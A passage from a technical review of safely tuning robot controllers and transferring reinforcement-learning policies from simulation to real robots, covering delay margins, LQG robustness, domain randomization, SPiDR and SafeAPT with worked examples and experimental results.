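Above this gain, the error overshoots and oscillates, as *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (2020) also explains. With a true delay of 0.05 s, the loop is fastest at $k = 7.4$ and unstable above $k = 31.4$:

| Gain $k$ | Simulator without delay | Robot with a delay of 0.05 s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.84 | Decays at 1.84 per second | Decays smoothly at about 2 per second |
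| 7.4 | Decays at 7.4 per second | Decays at about 20 per second |
| 20 | Decays at 20 per second | Oscillates, shrinking at about 6 per second |
| 31.4 | Decays at 31.4 per second | Oscillates at the edge of instability |
| 40 | Decays at 40 per second | Oscillates, doubling about every 0.2 s |

If the engineer does not know the delay and allows for 0.2 s, the formula for the fastest decay gives $k = 1/(0.2e) = 1.84$. Errors would decay at 5 per second if the delay were 0.2 s, but it is only 0.05 s, so the decay rate $a$ satisfies $ae^{-0.05a} = 1.84$, which gives $a \approx 2.04$ per second. A joint that starts with a constant error then needs about 2.3 seconds to reduce it to 1%, compared with 0.32 seconds at $k = 7.4$.

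This gain of 1.84 is more cautious than it looks, because the loop stays stable until the delay reaches 0.85 s, 17 times the true value. The engineer's overestimate of the delay contributes a factor of four to this margin, and the formula for the fastest decay contributes another factor of about 4.3. Even $k = 7.4$ would have been stable with a delay of 0.2 s, but its oscillations would have decayed at only about 0.2 per second, too slowly for a comfortable first trial.

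*Trajectory tracking control of kites with system delay* (Baayen, 2012) found the same pattern in a simulated kite whose steering approximately follows this equation. With a gain of 10 and no delay, the kite followed its path almost perfectly. Adding a delay of 0.2 s made its steering unstable, since $kd = 2$ exceeds $\pi/2$. Lowering the gain to $1/(ed)$, again 1.84, restored stability, but the kite followed its path somewhat less accurately.

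For a more complicated robot, the engineer can calculate how much delay a given controller tolerates. Finding the controller that tolerates the most is harder, and *An analytic interpolation approach* describes it as an open problem. In practice, the engineer can instead add the longest plausible delay to the model and discard any gains that make it unstable.

### What state estimation removes

Robots rarely measure their whole state. For example, a camera gives the angle of a pole, but software has to infer how fast the pole is turning. Software often does this with a *Kalman filter*, which combines the model's predictions with noisy measurements. Adding a Kalman filter to an LQR controller produces a *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* (LQG) controller, which Kashyap and Lessard note has no guaranteed stability margins.

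A small counterexample from 1978 shows how large the loss can be. Consider the unstable system

$$\dot{x}_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = x_2 + m u,$$

where the designer assumes an actuator strength of $m = 1$. With the cost $(x_1+x_2)^2 + u^2$, LQR gives $u = -4.24\,(x_1 + x_2)$. If the robot measures both states, the loop is stable for every $m$ above 0.47.

Now suppose the controller keeps the same feedback gains but measures only $x_1$, with noise, and a Kalman filter estimates the rest. When a random disturbance of unit intensity pushes both states equally and the measurement noise also has unit intensity, the loop becomes unstable once $m$ exceeds about 1.056, so an actuator 6% stronger than expected is enough to destabilize it. If the designer penalizes state errors 60 times as heavily and assumes a disturbance 60 times as intense, the limit falls to 1.01. The filter uses the assumed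 actuator strength to predict the state, so an error in that strength also corrupts the estimates the controller acts on.

Many LQG controllers are much more robust than this one, but the example shows that engineers cannot assume good margins. They have to calculate them for the complete loop, including the estimator, delays and actuators. Recent work still often simplifies this step. For example, Lavretsky and Krstic (2026), in *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems*, assume a direct measurement of an aircraft's sideslip angle, while noting that tactical aircraft often have to estimate it.

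Simpler estimators have a drawback too, because filtering adds delay. Marco and colleagues calculated the pole's velocity from successive angle measurements and smoothed it with a 10 Hz low-pass filter. Such a filter delays slow signals by about 23 milliseconds, by the standard formula. That would be almost half of the 0.05 s in the joint example, before counting any delay in the cameras or motors.

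### A linear-quadratic start on a real robot

Marco and colleagues used such a design as the starting point for learning. Their first controller used the LQR gains from their model. A Bayesian optimization algorithm then adjusted two of the weights in the LQR cost, and each new choice of weights produced new gains. Adjusting weights instead of gains limited the search to controllers that would stabilize the model, although they could still destabilize the real pole.

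With a short pole and their best model, the starting controller balanced successfully but was well short of the best available. After 20 two-minute balancing experiments, the algorithm had found weights that reduced the average cost by 31.9%.

The team then fitted a pole about twice as long and kept the old model. This time, the starting gains destabilized the system in the first trial. A likely reason, based on the pole's equation, is that the same hand acceleration turns the longer pole only about half as fast, and gravity's effect changes too. The LQR margins cover an error in the actuator's strength, but not arbitrary changes to the rest of the model.

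The algorithm recovered from this start and found a good controller within 20 experiments. A later search over four weights reduced the cost by about another 32%, though the team had to restart it twice to adjust its settings. The algorithm could recover only because the researchers accepted unstable trials. They stopped the arm whenever it exceeded its acceleration or position limits and gave the failed controller a fixed high cost. Unstable controllers appeared throughout the four-weight search.

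The study is good evidence that LQR can provide starting gains, but it doesn't demonstrate safe learning. The long pole's starting gains would not have qualified as SafeOpt's initial safe set, S0, and the 2026 race car also needed a safe start.

### Existing controllers and factory settings

The controller settings of a robot that already works are often the easiest starting point to justify. Engineers may have months of logs from which they can calculate the safety margins directly. They don't need to model friction or delay, because the controller has already operated with both.

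Factory settings can leave considerable room for improvement. Zagorowska and colleagues compared their learned gains with those from the automatic tuner built into the positioning stage. The tuner took two minutes, and its gains produced an average position error over ten locations that was 2.3 times that of the learned gains. The stage also took about 160 milliseconds to settle with the tuner's gains, compared with 120 with the learned ones. The tuner left one of the four gains at zero, the one used to anticipate the force needed for a commanded acceleration. The experiment compared finished tunings, so it does not show how quickly learning would have progressed from the factory gains.

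Engineers should copy existing gains as a complete set. In Zagorowska and colleagues' simulation, a position gain of 10 was safe, but raising it to 30 without changing the two velocity gains made the drive unstable. With different velocity gains, a position gain of 90 was just barely safe. A separate safe range for each gain would therefore have been misleading.

An old controller's record also applies only to the conditions in which it operated. Suppose a joint behaves like a spring and damper with stiffness $k$, damping $c$ and inertia $I$. Its damping ratio is

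$$\zeta = \frac{c}{2\sqrt{kI}}.$$

If a heavier tool doubles the inertia, a damping ratio of 0.7 falls to about 0.5, and the joint overshoots more. At four times the inertia, the ratio is 0.35. Years of reliable operation with a light tool are therefore weak evidence that the joint will work reliably with a heavy one.

### Demonstrations

For tasks such as pouring or inserting a plug, a person may find it easier to guide the robot than to describe the movement in equations. *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers in a handful of trials* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and colleagues, 2018) describes the basic method. Engineers record pairs of states and actions, fit a policy that reproduces the actions from the states, and use the fitted parameters as the starting point. Several demonstrations can also show which parts of the movement vary and which the expert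 repeats closely, although learning a policy that captures this variation usually takes more resources.

An expert can simplify the problem further by designing the policy's structure. The survey cites a policy for getting hold of a ball that had only four parameters, so optimizing it took 672 trials. A small policy like this is easier to search and check, but it is hard to reuse for another task. There may also be much better behaviour that its four parameters cannot express.

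Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues point out that demonstrations can be imperfect. Even perfect demonstrations leave gaps. If an expert never lets a pole lean more than three degrees, the recordings contain no example of how to recover from an eight-degree lean, and the fitted policy can only extrapolate a command. Small imitation errors can also accumulate and carry the robot into such states. Engineers can reduce this problem by asking the expert to demonstrate recoveries from deliberate, limited disturbances, and by adding a rule that stops the robot when it leaves the demonstrated region.

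Hazards that an expert avoids by habit are hard to identify from recorded demonstrations. A skilled operator may slow down near the edge of a table, keep cables clear of a joint or pause between movements while a motor cools. The recordings show these actions but not the reasons for them. If the reward favours speed, a learning algorithm will soon remove the slow movements and pauses. Engineers therefore need to ask why the expert takes each apparently unnecessary action and turn the answer into a constraint. Successful demonstrations alone cannot show where the safe limit is, because they all stay within it.

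### How mistakes show up

An underestimated delay usually appears as oscillation. In the joint example, the period at the edge of instability is exactly four times the delay. If a joint starts to swing with a period of 0.2 s as engineers raise its gain, 0.05 s is a reasonable first estimate of the missing delay. They can add this estimate to the model and recalculate the gains. Flexible parts can also cause oscillation, so engineers should measure the delay separately.

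Saturation is easier to miss, since the robot may continue to move smoothly. If the controller requests 20 N·m from a motor that can deliver only 10, the feedback is momentarily half as strong as intended, which is the lower limit of the guaranteed gain margin for an LQR controller. Raising the gains has no effect while the motor is at its limit. Comparing requested with delivered torque reveals saturation, which may not be apparent from position measurements alone.

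In an electric motor whose torque is proportional to current, heat losses in the windings grow with the square of torque, so 10% more torque produces about 21% more heat. The motor warms gradually, so a five-second trial may end long before it gets hot, but a hundred in a row may overheat it. The temperature limit therefore has to apply to the whole session, with enough time between trials for the motor to cool.

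A starting point that is safe only at the tested load or speed may cause no visible problem until conditions change. Marco and colleagues made a stable starting point unstable just by using a longer pole. Engineers can check for this by recalculating the margins with the heaviest load, highest speed and longest plausible delay combined, since changes that are harmless separately can destabilize the robot together. If no single setting is safe across that range, they can restrict the first trials to a narrower range or choose a separate starting point for each load and speed.

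## Deriving starting policies in a simulator

A neural-network policy has too many parameters for an engineer to derive from a linearized model, and most settings of those parameters would make the robot fail. In a simulator, these failures use only computing time. Engineers usually first calibrate the simulator on recordings from the real robot and decide which physical quantities remain uncertain. They then train policies across the possible values of those quantities and select one to run on the hardware.

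### Calibrating the simulator on safe recordings

A simulator $f$ predicts the robot's next state from its current state $s_t$, its action $a_t$ and a list $\psi$ of physical parameters such as friction and mass. With recordings of real states and actions, engineers can search for the parameters that predict best:

$$\hat{\psi} = \arg\min_{\psi} \sum_t \big\|s_{t+1} - f(s_t, a_t, \psi)\big\|^2.$$

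The recordings have to come from behaviour that is already safe, such as slow test movements or the normal operation of an existing controller, so they contain little information about the conditions in which the robot would fail. For example, if a small car drives around a bend with a radius of 1 m at 1 m/s, its tyres need a friction coefficient of only about 0.1, and the recording fits every higher coefficient equally well. At 2 m/s the same bend requires 0.41, so an engineer cannot tell from the slow recording whether a faster policy would make the car slide.

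Some parameters affect the recordings only in combination. If a motor's force is $ku$ and the robot's mass is $m$, the acceleration is $(k/m)u$, and recordings with a single load determine only the ratio $k/m$. A simulator with the right ratio but the wrong $k$ and $m$ may predict accurately until someone adds a payload. A missing delay, which destabilized the joint in the earlier example, can also go unnoticed, because at 0.1 m/s a delay of 50 milliseconds shifts the recorded position by only 5 millimetres.

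It is therefore safer to keep every parameter set that reproduces the recordings to within measurement noise than to keep only the best fit. Engineers should keep each set whole, because training on separate ranges for $k$ and $m$ would include combinations that do not match the recordings. Ranges for quantities the recordings do not constrain, such as the car's grip, have to come from knowledge of the materials. If no parameter set reproduces a recording that the engineers kept out of the fit, the simulator probably lacks some physical effect, and widening the parameter ranges will not add it.

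Researchers have automated parts of this step. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) reviews methods that adapt the distribution of simulator parameters to real data, for example by minimizing the discrepancy between real and simulated observations. Another method in the review trains a policy on each candidate distribution and searches for the distribution whose policy earns the most reward on the real robot. This search has to run the candidate policies on the hardware, so it suits robots that can tolerate some failures. The review also warns against choosing parameters that maximize the reward in simulation, since this can simply make the simulated task easier.

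### Why the simulator's best policy is a poor first choice

If we train in a single calibrated simulator until the reward stops rising, the best policy often leaves little room for error on the real robot.

For example, a robot arm might have to strike a puck so that the puck stops 1 m away, 10 cm before a boundary it must not cross. A puck that leaves the stick at speed $v$ slides a distance of $v^2/(2\mu g)$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $g$ is gravity. In a simulator with $\mu = 0.55$, the best strike launches the puck at 3.28 m/s, and it stops on target. If the real coefficient is 0.50, about 9% lower, the same strike sends the puck 10 cm too far, to the boundary.

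Training also favours policies that benefit from the simulator's mistakes. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this *simulation optimization bias* and warn that the resulting behaviour can damage the robot. It can arise even if the simulator's errors average out to zero. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true performance of policy $\pi$ and $\hat{J}(\pi)$ its performance in a simulator with random errors. Then

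$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\pi} \hat{J}(\pi)\Big] \;\geq\; \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{J}(\pi)\big] = \max_{\pi} J(\pi),$$

because the maximum on the left picks out policies whose errors happen to be favourable.

The same effect makes unsafe policies look safe. Suppose 100 policies each have a true expected cost of 6, over a budget of 5. If the simulator's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest of the 100 simulated costs will be about 3.5 on average. An engineer who chose that policy would believe it was well within budget. Averaging each cost over 25 simulators with independent errors would raise the lowest figure to about 5.5, and the engineer would rightly reject all 100 policies, but averaging cannot remove an error that all the simulators share.

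Muratore and colleagues therefore trained policies on randomized simulators and used an estimate of the bias to decide when to stop. In 2019 they reported that these policies worked on two physical systems without further training. This was evidence about performance, but trials on two robots in 2025 found that randomization did not keep a policy within a safety constraint on either one.

### Average performance or the worst case

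Domain randomization replaces the single simulator with many. Let $\xi$ stand for one choice of the uncertain parameters, $\mu$ (from here on) for the distribution from which training draws them, and $J_\xi$ and $C_\xi$ for a policy's expected reward and cost in that simulator. The usual version constrains the average cost:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[J_\xi(\pi)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[C_\xi(\pi)\big] \leq d.$$

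Worst-case, or *robust*, training instead requires the policy to meet the budget in every simulator within a set $\Xi$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\xi\in\Xi} J_\xi(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{\xi\in\Xi} C_\xi(\pi) \leq d.$$

The puck shows how far the results can differ. Suppose its friction coefficient lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.7, with every value equally likely, and that the cost is 1 if it crosses the boundary at 1.10 m. The average version has a budget of 0.1, so it permits crossings in a tenth of the simulators. The worst-case version permits none. These are the calculated sliding distances:

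| Training | Strike speed | Real friction 0.55 | Real friction 0.41 | Real friction 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator (0.55) | 3.28 m/s | 1.00 m | 1.34 m | 1.57 m |
| Average cost of at most 0.1 | 3.05 m/s | 0.86 m | 1.15 m | 1.35 m |
| Worst case | 2.94 m/s | 0.80 m | 1.07 m | 1.26 m |

The real table has only one friction coefficient. If it is 0.41, the strike from average training crosses the boundary every time, even though its average cost in simulation was exactly 0.1. Worst-case training avoids this but leaves the puck 20 cm short of the target on a table with the most typical friction. If the coefficient is 0.35, which is outside the assumed range, every strike listed in the table crosses the boundary.

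Worst-case training is also harder to carry out. High friction is worst for this task's reward, because the puck stops short, while low friction is worst for its cost. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) notes that such conflicts make the problem hard to solve, and that robust methods usually require engineers to change their training software substantially. Average training only needs many simulators running in parallel. Engineers who approximate the worst case by sampling simulators can also miss it. If 1% of the plausible simulators are dangerous, a random sample of 100 contains none of them 37% of the time.

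### Why randomization alone gives no guarantee

The puck example might suggest that a wide enough range of simulators would solve the problem. As and colleagues prove otherwise with a small example in which every simulator is close to reality. A robot chooses one of two actions and lands either in a state that gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every later step, or in one that gives neither. With illustrative values for their example, the chances of landing in the costly state are:

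| Action | In every simulator | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 60% | 70% |
| Cautious | 50% | 60% |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the costly state has a total discounted cost of 9. If the budget is 5.4, the bold action just meets it in simulation (0.6 × 9 = 5.4) and earns more reward, so training selects it. On the real robot, its cost is 6.3, which exceeds the budget. Because the simulators all share the same error, changing their weights has no effect, and taking the worst case over them would not help.

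As and colleagues found a similar problem in a more realistic test. They trained a simulated race car on a simple model that ignores the forces between tyres and ground, then tested it on a model that includes them. The car still violated its constraint after they widened the randomized range of the throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, because no value of that parameter can reproduce the missing tyre forces.

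### Training against disturbances

Engineers may not know which parameters to randomize. In *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025) address this by disturbing the policy's actions during training. They first train a cautious policy, the *guide*, in a controlled environment such as a simulator. The guide then helps a second policy, the *student*, learn the actual task in a new environment with unknown dynamics.

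Their theorem assumes that the set $U$ of dynamics the new environment might have is bounded. There is then a distance $\delta$ such that any policy that is safe for all dynamics within $\delta$ of the simulator's is also safe for all dynamics in $U$. The theorem also requires that both environments have the same actions, that the simulator's cost budget is no larger than the real one, and that real states can be translated into simulator states without losing information relevant to safety.

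The proof sets $\delta$ to the largest distance between the simulator's dynamics and any (translated) dynamics in $U$. A policy that is safe out to that distance is, by definition, also safe in the real environment. The theorem is a reason to train for robustness, but engineers could calculate $\delta$ only if they knew how wrong the simulator could be.

Zubia and colleagues approximate this robustness during training by adding random noise to the guide's actions, rewarding it for varied actions, or giving an adversary partial control. The adversary is a second policy that tries to maximize the guide's cost, and a number $\alpha$ sets its share of the control. Disturbing an action can imitate some errors in the dynamics, but not effects that no action produces, such as a sideways slide in a simulator without tyre forces. For example, raising the throttle from 0.50 to 0.55 has the same effect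 as a motor that is 10% stronger. A larger $\alpha$ protects against larger errors, but the link between $\alpha$ and $\delta$ can be calculated only in special cases, so the team chose $\alpha$ by experiment.

In many environments a policy that does nothing is safe under any dynamics, but a student would learn nothing from it, so Zubia and colleagues reward the guide for moving around. In their experiments, guides trained under disturbances tended to have lower worst-case costs without losing overall performance. In challenging environments, some of them transferred without any safety violation, while none of the guides trained without disturbances did. The student acts until an episode's first positive cost, then the guide takes over. This limits how much cost accumulates but cannot prevent the first violation.

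### SPiDR: a penalty for disagreement

SPiDR (Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization) keeps the simple averaging of domain randomization and adds a penalty to the cost wherever the simulators make different predictions about what will happen next. The policy therefore learns to avoid situations where those predictions are unreliable.

The theory starts from a bound on how much the real cost can exceed the simulated cost. As and colleagues measure the gap between a simulator $p_\xi$ and the real dynamics $p^*$ with the *Wasserstein distance* $D_W$, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one prediction into the other. If both predictions are certain, $D_W$ is the distance between the two predicted states. In the two-action example, the simulators misplace 10% of the probability and the two possible outcomes are one unit apart, so $D_W$ is 0.1.

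Their lemma states that

$$C_{p^*}(\pi) \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[C_{\xi}(\pi)\big] + \frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_{\xi,\pi}}\big[D_W(p_\xi, p^*)(s,a)\big].$$

Here $d_{\xi,\pi}$ describes how often the policy visits each state-action pair in simulator $\xi$, with less weight on later steps. $L_C$ limits how sharply the expected future cost can change between neighbouring states. The same simulator error therefore matters more near a cliff edge than in the middle of an empty room, and errors in places the policy never visits do not matter.

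In the two-action example, $L_C$ is 10 and the second term is 0.9. The bound for the bold action is then 6.3, which equals its true cost and exceeds the budget. The bound for the cautious action is 5.4, so it remains permitted.

To use the bound in training, As and colleagues replace the cost $c$ with a penalized cost:

$$\tilde{c}(s,a) = c(s,a) + \frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\max_{\xi\in\Xi} D_W(p_\xi, p^*)(s,a).$$

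Their main theorem is that any policy that solves the penalized problem in simulation also meets the budget on the real robot, $C_{p^*}(\tilde\pi) \leq d$. It requires the worst-case gap to be finite everywhere, the cost to have a known limit $L_C$ on its slope, and the penalized problem to have a solution.

The last requirement is serious. A discounted sum of per-step costs already contains a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, so this penalty is that many times as large as the lemma requires. The error is on the safe side, but in the two-action example it would add 9 to the cost instead of 0.9, and neither action would fit the budget.

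### Estimating the penalty

Nobody can calculate this penalty from simulation alone, because it depends on the real dynamics. SPiDR substitutes the disagreement among simulators:

$$v(s,a) = \sum_{j} \mathrm{Var}\big(s_{1,j}, \ldots, s_{n,j}\big), \qquad \tilde{c}(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda\, v(s,a).$$

At every training step, $n$ simulators with different parameters each predict the next state from the same state $s$ and action $a$. For each component $j$ of the state, such as the robot's forward speed, the algorithm computes the variance of the predictions $s_{1,j}, \dots, s_{n,j}$. It adds the sum of these variances, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, to the cost. The rest of the training software stays the same.

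Because $v$ is a variance, the penalty grows with the square of the standard deviation. If $\lambda = 45$ and the predictions differ in only one component, a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 0.45 to the cost and one of 0.2 adds 1.8. When As and colleagues mapped the disagreement for a simulated pole on a cart, it was greatest near the upright position, where a small push decides which way the pole falls.

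A second theorem connects the disagreement to the real gap. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, where engineers choose $\alpha$,

$$\max_{\xi\in\Xi} D_W(p_\xi, p^*)(s,a) \;\leq\; C_1 v(s,a) + C_2\varepsilon + r_n.$$

The remainder $r_n$ comes from sampling only $n$ simulators and shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. Adding simulators does not reduce $\varepsilon$, the assumed limit on how far the real robot and each simulator can be from the average of the randomized simulators. The theorem also assumes that predictions always vary by some minimum amount, which is why a large enough $\lambda$ can cover all the terms. Engineers cannot use the theorem to calculate $\lambda$, because the constants depend on quantities such as the number of possible states, which is infinite for a robot that moves continuously.

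Simulators can also agree on a wrong prediction, and then only the assumed $\varepsilon$ accounts for the error. In the two-action example, their predictions vary only by chance, and the variance is slightly higher for the cautious action (0.25) than for the bold one (0.24). A weight of 3.6 would still permit only the cautious action. With a larger weight, no policy would fit the budget, and with a smaller one, the policy could choose the bold action some of the time. On their conference poster, As and colleagues call disagreement "a good heuristic", which fairly describes its status on a real robot.

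Tangri and Calliess (2026) point out in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* that the guarantee therefore applies to the training procedure and its assumed set of simulators rather than to one policy on one robot.

### SPiDR on two robots

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog. They trained every policy only in simulation.

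The car had to reach a goal without hitting tyres. The cost of a collision was the car's kinetic energy at that moment, so faster crashes had a higher cost. Each step outside the permitted area had a cost of 1. The Go1 had to walk and turn on command, with a cost of 1 for each step in which any joint entered the outer quarter of its range, where the legs can collide with each other.

| | Race car | Unitree Go1 |
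|---|---|---|
| Real trials per policy | 5 | 10 |
| SPiDR | Met the cost budget | Met the cost budget; completed all trials without falling |
| Domain randomization | Met the budget in simulation, exceeded it on the robot | Met the budget in simulation, exceeded it on the robot |
| RAMU, a robust training method | Not part of the robot comparison | Followed commands in 12 ± 4.8% of trials, fell in the rest |

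The researchers plot the accumulated costs but don't give the values, so these trials show more clearly that SPiDR stayed within budget than how far below it stayed. They repeated the Go1 experiment with a different learning algorithm and found the same pattern. The comparison with RAMU is weaker evidence for SPiDR, because RAMU trained on a single simulator without domain randomization. As and colleagues suggest that this probably explains the falls.

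Caution did not reduce performance much on these robots. On the Go1, SPiDR and domain randomization lost similar amounts of reward when their policies moved from simulation to the robot. On the car, SPiDR earned more reward because the policies from domain randomization drove too fast and often overshot the goal. In other tasks, the penalty could keep a robot away from places that are rewarding and safe but hard to simulate.

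The team also tried a simpler form of caution on the car, keeping ordinary domain randomization but tightening the cost budget in simulation to 7.5 and then to 0. This reduced the real cost, but not enough to meet the constraint. With a budget of 0, the training algorithm failed to find a policy that met the budget even in simulation. A tighter budget also imposes the same extra caution everywhere, including where the simulator is accurate.

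The experiments still needed some real data to tune $\lambda$. As and colleagues recommend finding the range of $\lambda$ where the penalty is about as large as the ordinary cost, and first running the policy with the largest $\lambda$ in this range on the robot. They then recommend lowering $\lambda$, which puts a less cautious policy on the robot each time, until the measured cost is close to the budget. For the car, they tested $\lambda$ values of 0, 45, 55, 60 and 65, and the policy trained with 45 was safe and performed well. The first run can be safe without any real data only if the initial $\lambda$ is large enough, which engineers have to judge from their knowledge of the simulator.

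### Selecting a policy before the first run

After training, engineers usually have several policies from different random seeds, penalty weights or stages of training. If they pick the one with the lowest cost on the simulators used for training, they reintroduce simulation optimization bias. They can avoid this by choosing a policy on one set of simulators and measuring its cost on another.

Ideally, some of the test simulators contain physics that the training simulators lack. In six simulated tasks, As and colleagues did this by changing properties that had stayed fixed during training, such as the length of a walking robot's torso, or by adding tyre forces to the car. SPiDR met the constraint in all six tasks, and domain randomization met it in none. In the three tasks where the team varied the number of simulators used to measure disagreement, eight were enough to meet the constraint,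 and using up to 32 added little training time.

A policy's average cost over the test simulators can be low even if the policy is dangerous in one of them, while the single worst result may be an outlier. Zubia and colleagues suggest averaging over the worst portion of the simulators instead. With 200 test simulators and a portion of 5%, an engineer would compare policies by their average cost in the ten worst. Only policies that keep this average within the budget should then be compared on reward.

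### Repertoires: preparing many policies

Choosing a single policy in simulation is risky if the real robot differs from the simulators in an unexpected way. Engineers can instead prepare a large collection of different policies, a *repertoire*, and use trials on the robot to choose one.

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2015) introduced an influential version. As *SafeAPT* (Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) describes it, a simulated six-legged robot first learned many ways of walking forward. When the real robot had a damaged leg, Bayesian optimization searched these gaits for one that still worked. Some gaits barely used the damaged leg, so the robot could walk without a simulation of the damage. The search also had few dimensions, because it compared types of gait instead of the policies' many parameters. But the method did not prevent the robot from trying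 a harmful gait during the search.

In *Safety-aware robot damage recovery using constrained Bayesian optimization and simulated priors* (2016), Papaspyros, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues added safety by storing gaits with different safety scores and using a constrained search to choose among them. But Kaushik and colleagues point out that a new goal requires a new repertoire, which typically takes several hours to compute, and that each additional safety constraint adds a dimension to the search.

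### SafeAPT step by step

Kaushik and colleagues designed SafeAPT (Safety-Aware Policy Transfer) to reuse one repertoire for many goals. Their main example is a robot arm that hits an ice-hockey puck to a chosen place on a table. A policy's outcome is where the puck stops, and its safety score is the puck's smallest distance from the table's edge, which must be at least 10 cm.

The first stage takes place in simulation. An algorithm called MAP-Elites divides the possible outcomes into cells and keeps at most one policy in each:

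1. Draw several simulators at random, here with friction coefficients between 0.4 and 0.7.
2. Run a set of random policies in all of them. For each policy, record the average outcome and the lowest safety score.
3. Place each policy in the cell for its average outcome. If two policies fall into the same cell, keep the one with the higher safety score.
4. Pick a stored policy at random, change it slightly and test it in every simulator. Add it to the repertoire if its cell is empty or if it is safer than the policy already there.
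5. Repeat the previous step until the computing budget runs out.

The result is a set of strikes that send the puck to different parts of the table, each with the best worst-case safety score the search found. Because the search selects a strike separately for each outcome, a policy that does nothing cannot fill the whole repertoire. However, the worst case covers only the sampled simulators. The outcome is also an average, so the puck may stop somewhere else on a table with unusual friction.

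The second stage takes place on the robot. Engineers choose a goal, and the algorithm computes how much reward each stored policy would have earned for that goal in simulation. It then fits two Gaussian processes, one for reward and one for safety, which start from the simulated scores and change as real measurements arrive. Before each trial, it removes every policy whose lower confidence bound on safety is below the limit $c_{\min}$. A policy with outcome $x$ remains only if

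$$\mu_c(x) - \kappa\,\sigma_c(x) \geq c_{\min},$$

where $\mu_c$ is the predicted safety score, $\sigma_c$ its uncertainty and $\kappa$ the required degree of caution. Among the remaining policies, the algorithm runs the one with the highest expected improvement in reward, then updates both models.

SafeAPT takes its initial safe set, S0, from the simulator, whereas SafeOpt needs engineers to supply one. S0 contains the policies that pass the filter before the first trial, based on their simulated scores and the assumed uncertainty. For example, with a limit of 10 cm, $\kappa = 2$ and an initial uncertainty of 4 cm, a strike needs a simulated worst-case distance of at least 18 cm to pass. In a simulated landing task with a minimum altitude of 40 m and a goal of 100 m, the lander started by hovering at about 200 m and moved lower over the following trials. If the simulated scores are too optimistic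 in some region, a dangerous policy there can pass the filter, a problem discussed further in the section on errors in controller tuning.

Kaushik and colleagues derive a formula which implies that, if the Gaussian process is accurate, a permitted policy has at most a 2.3% chance of violating the limit in each trial when $\kappa = 2$. Over 15 independent trials, the chance of at least one violation could be as high as 29%. With $\kappa = 3$, that upper bound falls to about 2%. The team tuned the settings of the Gaussian processes and the search by transferring policies between simulators with different dynamics, so the degree of caution also came from simulation.

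### SafeAPT on a real arm

In 2022, Kaushik and colleagues reported trials with a Kuka arm, a plastic floorball stick and a whiteboard as the playing surface. They placed the target 10 cm from the safety boundary. Each policy encoded the arm's movement in 119 numbers. They ran eight experiments of 15 strikes each, computing a new repertoire for each experiment.

SafeAPT was compared with three alternatives. One used the stored safety scores without updating them with real measurements. Another built its repertoire in only one simulator. The third, constrained Bayesian optimization, searched the 119 parameters directly without a repertoire.

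| Method | Highest reward before a violation (maximum 1) | Violations per 15 strikes |
|---|---|---|
| SafeAPT | 0.97 ± 0.04 | 0.0 |
| Stored safety scores only | 0.89 ± 0.15 | 4.4 ± 4.4 |
| Repertoire from one simulator | 0.79 ± 0.31 | 3.0 ± 1.6 |
| No repertoire | 0.43 ± 0.35 | 0.72 ± 0.86 |

The alternative that relied on stored scores had access to the same worst-case simulations as SafeAPT, yet almost a third of its strikes were unsafe. On this robot, neither a good worst-case score in simulation nor updating the safety model without varied simulators was enough. The method without a repertoire had few violations but made little progress on the task.

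SafeAPT's 120 strikes without a violation are encouraging but too few to show that violations are very rare. If the strikes were independent, a true violation rate of up to 2.5% would still be compatible with the result at 95% confidence. But strikes within one experiment share a repertoire and a safety model, so it is better to count experiments. Eight experiments without a violation are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31% per experiment. In simulation, in 15 runs of 20 episodes each, SafeAPT had about one violation in the hockey task, five in a task where an arm had to avoid forbidden regions, and none in the landing task.

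A repertoire contains only the policies in its cells, so even the best one may be mediocre. Kaushik and colleagues suggest refining it afterwards with an algorithm such as SafeOpt, using it as the initial safe set. They note that Bayesian optimization on physical robots is limited in practice to about ten parameters, so this would not work directly for a strike with 119 parameters. More recent robot experiments have mostly taken a single cautious policy from the simulator, as with SPiDR in 2025 and the race car that continued learning in 2026.

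### Comparing the choices

The main practical difference is what engineers have to know about the simulator's errors before the robot first moves.

| Method | What engineers need to know | What it promises | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy in one calibrated simulator | Accurate values for every parameter that affects safety | Safety in that simulator | Small errors use up the margin, and training favours policies that benefit from them |
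| Domain randomization | A plausible distribution of parameters | Average cost within budget in simulation | The real robot is one of the bad cases, or has physics that every simulator lacks |
| Worst-case training | A set of simulators that includes the real robot | Cost within budget throughout the set | The set is too narrow, or so wide that no useful policy remains |
| Guide trained under disturbances | How strong the disturbances must be to cover the real differences | Safety for all dynamics within a distance that engineers can rarely calculate | The real difference is larger, or no change of action can imitate it |
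| SPiDR | A limit on the gap and a large enough penalty weight | Expected cost within budget on the real robot, if the assumptions hold | The simulators agree on a wrong prediction, or the penalty weight is too small |
| SafeAPT | Plausible dynamics, a measurable safety score and a realistic uncertainty for it | A limited chance of violation in each trial, if the safety model is accurate | Simulated scores are too optimistic before real data can correct them, or no stored policy suits the robot |

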